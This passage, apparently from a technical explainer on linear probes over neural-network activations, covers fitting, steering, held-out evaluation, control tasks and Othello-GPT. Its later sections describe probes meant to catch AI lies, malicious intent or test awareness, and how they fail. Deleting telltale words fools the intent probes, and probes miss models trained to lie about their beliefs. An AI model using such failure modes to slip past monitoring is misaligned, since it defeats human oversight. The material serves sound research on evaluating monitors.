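# Linear probes on neural-network activations: reading, editing and independent evaluation

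## What a linear probe is and which data it is fitted on

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network, which stays fixed, to find out what information a given part of the network holds. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a sentence is grammatical, or in which decade a named person was born, then that layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, and researchers use such directions to change what a network does while it runs. How well a probe serves either purpose depends heavily on which examples it is fitted on.

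### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, a vector h with d entries.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its own output to it:

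r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾

Here Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. A probe placed after layer 8 therefore takes as input the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the first eight layers. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. No individual entry is therefore special, so researchers usually discuss directions rather than single entries.

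The layers also take their input from the stream through linear maps (leaving aside a normalisation step), which gives some reason to expect linear probes to work. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature the network decodes through a linear map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output head in place of the usual linear one. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in those runs too. So a network can hold an answer that a linear probe misses, and researchers have to check case by case whether a property is linearly decodable.

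### How to fit and score a probe

For an activation h, the probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector with one weight per entry of h, and b is a constant. The vector w is the probe direction. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on interpretability, gives the procedure in four steps: run labelled examples through the network and save the activations, freeze the network, fit w and b, and test on examples left out of the fit.

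When the property is a class, the usual method is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and picks the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical version, with y = 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and minimises

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

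over N sentences. When the property is a quantity f, such as a year, least squares takes over and minimises Σ(w·h + b − f)². Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fit the birth years of people named in 8,000 prompts this way, from a 4,096-entry activation in the language model Llama-2-7B. Adding λ‖w‖² to the least-squares sum gives ridge regression. The added term is the ridge penalty, a cost on large weights, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the fit is ordinary least squares. The term α‖w‖² in the logistic loss is the same kind of penalty under another letter.

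A penalty on weights depends on the units of h, because an entry that varies little needs a large weight to affect the probe's output and is therefore penalised more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) deals with this by standardising each of the 2,560 entries to mean zero and unit variance before fitting, using means and variances from the training examples only. Editing the network with such a probe requires undoing the scaling. If the standardised weights are u and the standard deviations are σ, the weight on the i-th raw entry is uᵢ/σᵢ, and the vector of these raw weights can point in a quite different direction from u.

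A common measure of how well a probe predicts classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off, and a probe can't raise it by always predicting the more common class. If one example in a hundred is positive, a probe that always answers "no" has 99% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

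### The first probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under this name. At each layer of an image classifier, Alain and Bengio fitted a multiclass logistic regression to predict the same classes as the network, and they blocked gradients from the probes to the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

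Alain and Bengio began by asking why classification gets easier with depth, even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw contents of its file. The file contains at least as much information, but a person who needs to run away can only use the picture. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than the amount of information in the technical sense.

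On a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the network's weights were still random, so a good probe score at some layer need not reflect anything the network learned. After training, the error fell at almost every layer. On ResNet-50, a network pretrained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the probes' validation error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the last. Between neighbouring blocks it rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. The training objective applies only to the final output, so it does not require this steady improvement.

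Alain and Bengio found a similar trend in Inception v3, another image classifier. Some of its layers have several hundred thousand features, and a full probe on the largest would take up gigabytes, so they fitted each probe on 1,000 randomly chosen features. They also limited the number of features because a probe with too many can overfit, which makes its readings meaningless.

The last experiment used probes to diagnose a fault in a deliberately absurd 128-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits. A shortcut connection let the signal bypass the first half of the network. The network trained, and the fault was not visible from its loss alone, but the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

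### Editing activations along a direction

Alain and Bengio designed their probes not to affect the network. An intervention, however, changes the activations during a forward pass, and the remaining layers then compute with the changed values. Let v be either a probe's w or the difference of means (the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other), scaled to length one. Any activation h is the sum of a part along v and a remainder η at right angles to it, h = (v·h)v + η. The common edits all replace the part along v and leave η unchanged.

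Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

If v is a probe's weight vector w scaled to unit length, adding αv to the activation raises the probe's score by α‖w‖. To shift the score by exactly δ, a researcher sets α = δ/‖w‖. Emneby and colleagues use the same method for readouts with several dimensions, replacing the division with a pseudoinverse.

Erasure projects the direction out:

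h′ = h − (v·h)v

Afterwards every activation has the value zero along v, so a readout along v alone gives the same answer for every input.

Swapping brings in the value from another input, the source:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

Emneby and colleagues give Llama-2-7B a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and swap in the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model relies on v for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. Swapping has an advantage over steering here because the network produced the new value itself for a real input, and the second person's known birth year provides the right answer.

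For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so v·h = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose value along v is 5. Erasure gives (0.8, −0.6), whose value along v is 0. Swapping in a source value of −1 gives (0.2, −1.4). We can't tell from this arithmetic what later layers will do with the new vector.

### Fitting on examples the network has not memorised

The network and the probe are trained separately, each on its own data, so a researcher who reports "using validation data" may have done any of three things. They may have fitted the probe on examples the network never trained on. They may have fitted many probes and chosen a layer or a penalty by the scores on held-out examples. Or they may have edited activations with one probe and judged the result with an evaluation probe fitted on separate data, because a steering edit raises the first probe's score by construction. These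 precautions guard against different errors, and a study can take one without the others.

One reason to fit a probe on examples the network was not trained on is that a large network can memorise individual training examples, including their oddities. For a memorised example, the late layers may place the activation on the correct side of the boundary even if the example's general features would have put it on the wrong side. A probe fitted and scored on such activations looks accurate because of memorisation, which does not help with new inputs. Its weights also reflect the activations of memorised examples, which may differ from those of new examples of the same kind.

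Some of the clearest measurements come from research on image and text classifiers that was not designed to study probes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the last layer of trained classifiers with a new one fitted by logistic regression on the frozen activations below it, which is effectively a linear probe. In one of their benchmarks, Waterbirds, the task is to classify the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background usually matches the bird. The most common pairing of bird and background has 3,498 training images and the rarest has 56. They refitted the last layer once on the network's own training data and once on held-out data, each time with equal numbers of images from every pairing, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the pairing the classifier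 handles worst.

| Benchmark | Original network (%) | Refitted on training data (%) | Refitted on held-out data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 74.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 71.5 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 |

Layers fitted on held-out data did better than layers fitted on training data on all four datasets. The amount of data could explain some of this on Waterbirds, where the held-out set has about 500 examples and a balanced set drawn from the training images has only 4 × 56 = 224. It cannot explain the result on MultiNLI, where the smallest group, which limits the size of a balanced set, has 1,521 training examples and only 613 held-out ones.

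Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap to a shift in the activations. In their plots of Waterbirds activations, training and test images from the rare groups lay in different places, but only if the network had trained on those rare images. They also trained networks without the rare groups, then refitted the last layer on training data that included them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, with a smaller gain on MultiNLI and none on Waterbirds (89.9% against 90.2%). *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) is motivated by the same concern, that the activations of memorised examples may not represent their group at test time.

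Later work suggests that holding data out matters less than it first seemed. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported a "free lunch" in which refitting on held-out data seemed to help even when that data was as imbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both sets and found clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They had expected a different explanation, that training activations cluster tightly around their class averages while held-out activations do not, but the clustering was similar in both sets.

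The comparison in the table still holds, since both refits used balanced groups, but refitting on balanced training data already brought most of the gain on Waterbirds (15.3 of 18.0 points) and CelebA (33.8 of 41.4). On CivilComments it brought only 2.4 of 14.5 points. A network that memorises training labels can also keep much of the useful information in its layers. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained on partly shuffled labels whose layers still held information that predicted the true labels of new examples.

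All these networks had trained on the labels that the new layer was to predict. The inflation is probably smaller for language models, because they train on the next token and most properties that people probe for were never their labels, but none of these experiments measured it. Using fresh examples is still an easy precaution.

### Choosing among probes, and the untouched test set

The probe's own data also need to be split into training and test sets, with related examples kept together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* pairs each question with an immediate and a long-term answer, and always puts both in the same set. Otherwise the test examples would not really be new, because the probe could exploit question wording it had seen in training.

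Few researchers fit just one probe. They fit one per layer, often at several penalty strengths, and keep the best, and the score of the best is then too high. Say a researcher has 2,000 labelled examples and follows the split that Bau Lab calls standard: 80% for fitting, 10% for validation, 10% for testing. That leaves 200 validation examples. The researcher fits 20 probes, and each has a true accuracy of 0.70. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

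√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

If the probes' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value of 0.70, or 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.032 ≈ 0.76. It is 0.75 or higher in roughly three out of four such comparisons. The probe with that score is no better than the other nineteen and will average 0.70 on new examples. With 2,000 validation examples, the highest score would average about 0.72.

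Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes on the same examples, so picking the best layer inflates accuracy less than it would if the probes' errors were independent. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this inflation for probes that recover facts about spelling, with 12 layers to choose from and 800 examples per task. Depending on the task, the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy obtained by choosing the layer without using the examples it was scored on. Twelve independent probes with true accuracy 0.70 would have given a difference of about 0.026.

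Other studies find larger gaps between validation and test scores. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), nine of 12 models scored lower on the test split than on validation. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 4.3% of the score and the largest was 14.1%. The test runs also used fewer random seeds, which adds noise to the comparison.

A validation set can also contain much less information than its size suggests. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in language models that call external tools, used 2,560 responses per model to choose a layer. For one model, Qwen, only two of the valid responses contained an unsafe action, and both came from the same one of 11 scenario families. The study resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty, and 3,491 of the resamples gave no score because they contained only one class. That proportion is close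 to (10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.35, the chance of missing one particular family when drawing 11 families with replacement.

The remedy is a third set of examples, used neither to fit probes nor to choose among them. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) used such a set when they probed six language models for whether a document answers a search query. They kept all documents for a query in the same set. They fitted probes at every layer with 13 penalty strengths, chose the layer and penalty on validation queries, and scored the chosen probe once on test queries. For comparison, they also computed an "oracle" that picks the layer by its test score, but they based no claims on it. The oracle did no better in six of 18 comparisons, and its largest advantage was 0.037 on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

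The same rule applies to a choice between kinds of probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares ordinary probes with probes built on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. It selects the method with the best validation score and counts only that method's test score. Picking the best of many autoencoder probes by test score could have made the technique look useful when it was not. A test set can be used this way only once. If a researcher sees a disappointing test score and then tries another layer, those examples have become validation data, and the next claim needs new test examples.

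## What a probe can and cannot recover from a hidden layer

Researchers have used probes to argue that a layer contains some information, that a linear readout can extract it, and that the network relies on it. Testing on held-out examples makes a probe's score trustworthy, but a good score directly supports only the first two claims.

### Present, decodable and used

Let y be a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, and let h be the activation at some layer. The activation h contains information about y if knowing h changes the probabilities of y's possible values. The property is linearly decodable from h if a linear probe fitted on some activations predicts y on held-out activations better than a guess made without h. The network uses the information if changing the part of h that carries y to match a different value changes the output in the way that value requires.

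The claim that a hidden layer contains some piece of information is weak, since even the raw image file in Alain and Bengio's comparison contains the information that there is a lion. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves the whole input.

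Any information that a linear probe can decode from a layer is present there, but the network may not use it. The network may also use information that the probe misses. Saurez and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, and it used answers that a linear probe mostly missed. To illustrate information that is decodable but unused, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine an uncle whose share tips are so reliably wrong that a listener can forecast prices well by reversing them. The uncle buys shares on his own opinions, so the reversed tips are not his beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

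A probe's score alone can't show that the model uses the property being probed. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the hidden layer to write in a new value for the property or remove it, though removal has complications.

### A label that a linear probe cannot find

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Let y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. The two coordinates determine y completely, and a linear probe gives these scores:

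| x₁ | x₂ | y | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b |

The score of (1, 0) is higher than that of (0, 0) by w₁, and the score of (0, 1) is lower than that of (1, 1) by the same amount. The other two comparisons between a positive and a negative give differences of w₂ and −w₂, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. Both classes have the average activation (½, ½), so the difference of means is zero. Logistic regression sets both weights to zero and outputs a probability of one half for every input.

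Accuracy is a slightly more lenient measure. Picking a cut-off by hand and answering "1" whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 gets three of the four points right, but no cut-off gets all four.

If the next layer adds a third coordinate, x₃ = x₁x₂, a linear probe on the three coordinates can recover y perfectly, because y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. The new coordinate adds no information, since it is computed from the first two. A probe with its own hidden layer would have recovered y from the original two coordinates by computing the product itself. Its success would be weaker evidence about the network, because the probe would have done some of the computation.

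### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

The best-known case of a failed linear probe turned out to involve an XOR. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

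Li and colleagues trained probes to recover whether each square on an Othello board was black, white or empty. The error of the linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network, the error of these nonlinear probes stayed above 25%, so their flexibility alone does not explain the result. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

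"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained on Othello moves used the board state that a probe could recover from its activations. The experiment adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed for one chosen square, repeated this through the later layers, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is good evidence that the network used the board state, because its predictions followed the edit even on boards that never appeared in training.

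In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. They flipped a disc by adding the matching probe direction to the residual stream at each layer.

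| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) | Errors per position after flipping a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 | not tested |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7 | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 | 0.10 |
| No edit | | | 2.72 |

Adding a single vector at each layer worked about as well as gradient descent. It worked better for removing a disc from the board, with 0.02 errors against 0.11 for gradient descent.

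The old labels, black and white, failed because a disc's colour is an XOR of two other features. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and t be 1 if black is about to move. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the network and found that a linear probe can also recover whose turn it is, with over 99% accuracy, so m and t are both linearly decodable even though the colour mostly isn't.

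The linear probes' error rates fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on about 0.53 + 0.47/2 ≈ 76% of squares. The linear black-and-white probes reached about 80% in the original experiments and 75% in the later ones.

When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have picked a label that the network does not represent in that form. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example where the natural label is unclear. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law.

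According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), language models arrange periodic concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on the circle, a linear probe can separate Wednesday from the other six, but a linear regression that numbers the days from 1 to 7 will do badly because days 7 and 1 are neighbors. The survey also cautions that a linear representation of one feature is no evidence that another feature has one.

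Othello-GPT also shows that a high probe score can overstate what a network has learned. Baldwin trained a second network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, and a linear probe recovered the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. A probe for the same property reached 93% on the ordinary network, which had never trained on such games. Players who favour a corner fill it with discs, so a network that tracks the board also carries information about the preference. Only the six-point difference suggests that the second network represents the preference separately, and Baldwin's steering attempts gave only limited further evidence that it does. They sometimes changed the most likely move but never fully reversed the network's preference from one corner to the opposite one.

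A network may clearly use a representation without depending on it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions (0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit), which suggests that the network has more than one way to find a legal move.

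### Control tasks

The Othello experiments compared the trained network with one that had random weights, to avoid crediting the trained network with what the probe itself learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed another safeguard, which is to refit the same probe on labels that have no linguistic meaning and measure how well it predicts them.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an older language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for all its occurrences, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

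The control task assigns each word one random tag and uses it for every occurrence of that word. A probe that memorises these tags can do well on new sentences, because most test words also occur in the training sentences. The task therefore measures how accurate a probe can become by memorising words. It could not do this if every occurrence had its own random tag, because no probe could then beat chance on new sentences, however much it had memorised.

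The control-task gap is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call it "selectivity", a word with other uses in work on steering. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tagging. The untrained layer is a randomly initialised network that takes ELMo's basic word vectors as input.

| Probe | Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
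| Linear | first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | first | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the random one. It also mislabels proper nouns that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals much more often than the linear probe does. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe separately detects signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a name, then combines them itself.

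The gap also changes the comparison between layers. It differs by nearly 11 points between ELMo's second layer and an untrained one. ELMo's layer is only 0.3 points better on accuracy, which alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and a probe can read it more easily from the untrained layer.

A nonlinear probe can be worth using even when its gap is small. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, one nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random version, a negative gap. The simpler probe had a positive gap but scored only 89.0% on the real task, so it may have missed some syntax that the layer encodes nonlinearly. Smaller nonlinear probes are a reasonable compromise. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the gap for part-of-speech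 tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during fitting, did not reliably help.

Other researchers have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) while control tags never do, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this objection, since the same kind of linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on random tags depending on the layer. The control score therefore reflects the activations too, which makes the gap between real-task and control accuracy most useful for comparing probes on one layer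 and harder to interpret across layers.

A control task also has to preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning let a model recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information besides position.

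A large gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones does not show that the activations encode the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that they do. If the word "bomb" appears in every dangerous request in the dataset and in no harmless one, a probe for dangerous requests could detect only that word and still have as large a gap as possible, with perfect accuracy on the real labels and near-chance accuracy on random ones.

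### Telltale words and formats

*The Illusion of Intent* examines linear probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. These probes often get near-perfect scores, even on datasets they were not fitted on. Deleting the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

If the deletions had only removed the signal the probe relied on, its score would have fallen to 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one at least nine times out of ten, so the edited prompts still carried a signal, but the probe used it in the wrong direction. Perhaps the deletions made malicious prompts resemble the harmless ones from the training data. Either way, the original score of 1.0 was poor evidence that the probe had detected intent. The same work also uses a cleaner test, in which harmless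 and malicious prompts share the same vocabulary and differ only in intent.

A probe can detect a prompt's format instead of the intended property, just as easily as it can detect vocabulary. Some researchers have fitted probes for "evaluation awareness", an internal signal that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. But test questions usually have a distinctive format, with numbered options and fixed templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separates a prompt's purpose from its format, using a two-by-two set of datasets and rewritten prompts. The linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their style.

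A simple check is to withhold the material that the probe is supposed to need. Hallucination probes for document-based question answering should compare the answer with the document and detect answers it does not support. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* gave the model the answer without the question or the document. On a set of questions about long financial texts, the full probe scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of its advantage over the baseline. Most of what looked like checking against a source therefore came from the wording of the answers. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions with human-written answers and no documents. In another test, where a language model generated the wrong answers, the answer alone did nearly as well as the full input. The severity of the problem thus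 depends on how the wrong answers were written.

### Truth and negation

A reliable truth probe might reveal when a language model outputs a statement that it represents internally as false. Levinstein and Herrmann tested one method for building such probes on LLaMA 30B. The probes were small multilayer neural networks, not linear probes, and were trained on plain statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. On held-out scientific facts, their accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the LLaMA layer used. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 37% to 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

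Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

Many properties coincide with truth on a limited dataset, so a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect "true and not negated", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" and score just as well. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by choosing examples carefully, but not all of them, because they can only train on statements whose truth they can label with confidence.

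Probes fitted without labels can also detect something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues (2022), takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose outputs for the two add up to 1, with one close to 0 and the other close to 1. A probe that detects truth would meet both conditions, but so would one that detects the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes detected negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

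Below-chance scores on negated statements suggest that a probe has learned "true XOR negated" instead of "true". The two give identical labels on plain statements but opposite labels on negated ones, so a probe that learned the XOR will be systematically wrong on negated statements. Marks raised this danger in 2024, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses it using a small network in which a linear probe can read both a feature and its XOR with another feature. In that network, reading the XOR takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading the plain feature does (16.3 against 6.8, with one weight per group of neurons), so a ridge penalty should favour the plain feature.

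That protection works only if the layer has computed the plain feature. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted penalised linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements.

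Poulis and colleagues trace the change to two directions described in earlier work, *Truth is Universal*. One separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and the other reverses for negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction explained more than the reversing one after that. Two studies, one probing only layer 7 and the other only layer 20, could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model has a general truth direction.

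*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and argues that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It found that probes generalised strongly across simple logical changes to a statement, though it set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* fitted about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets. When tested on a new dataset, 36% of the probes from middle and late layers reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe fitted directly on that dataset. This measure can overstate how well a probe generalises, because if the best probe is only 62.5% accurate on a two-way choice, random guessing reaches 80% of its accuracy. The author checked the reference accuracies and considered them sensible. A comment on the same post reports that probes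 on the larger Llama-2-70B often transferred to negated statements, including sets where the true statements sounded less likely than the false ones, so those probes can't have been reading likelihood alone.

Negation is easier for probes than statements that require counting or arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe fitted on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one fitted on a two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Similarly, probes did well on equations with one operation and much worse on those with two or three. Despite these low scores, the model could still hold the answer in nonlinear form or at a token that nobody probed.

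The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the fitted truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

Lie detection is hard because a probe must separate truth from everything that usually accompanies it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. In that comparison, a probe cannot tell the answers apart just by detecting that the model is playing a role.

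*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lies that models tell because a prompt asks for them with lies that models tell because of their training. Across 31 models, two kinds of activation probe detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Both performed much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. A separate model that read the 13 models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), but the comparison favoured it because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

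## Why the best classifier is often not the best steering direction

A direction can separate two classes of activations well and still steer badly, because the network's later layers may not respond to it in the intended way. This can happen even if the probe has found the right property rather than a word that tends to occur with it. Much of the reason is geometric, and an example with two coordinates can explain it.

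### The difference of means and the discriminant direction

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and the negative examples. The difference of means is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

This formula ignores how the examples scatter around their averages. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that dates from 1936, takes the scatter into account. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation varies among examples of the same class, and how the entries vary together. The discriminant direction is

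w = Σ⁻¹d

The inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions where examples within a class vary a lot and raises it on directions where they vary little. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no linear direction separates them better than the discriminant direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression also finds this direction under those conditions, given unlimited data. The discriminant direction is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the logistic probes that most researchers fit.

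Suppose the class averages differ by d = (1, 0), and within each class the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Then the within-class covariance Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), all divided by 0.19, so w = Σ⁻¹d is proportional to (1, −0.9).

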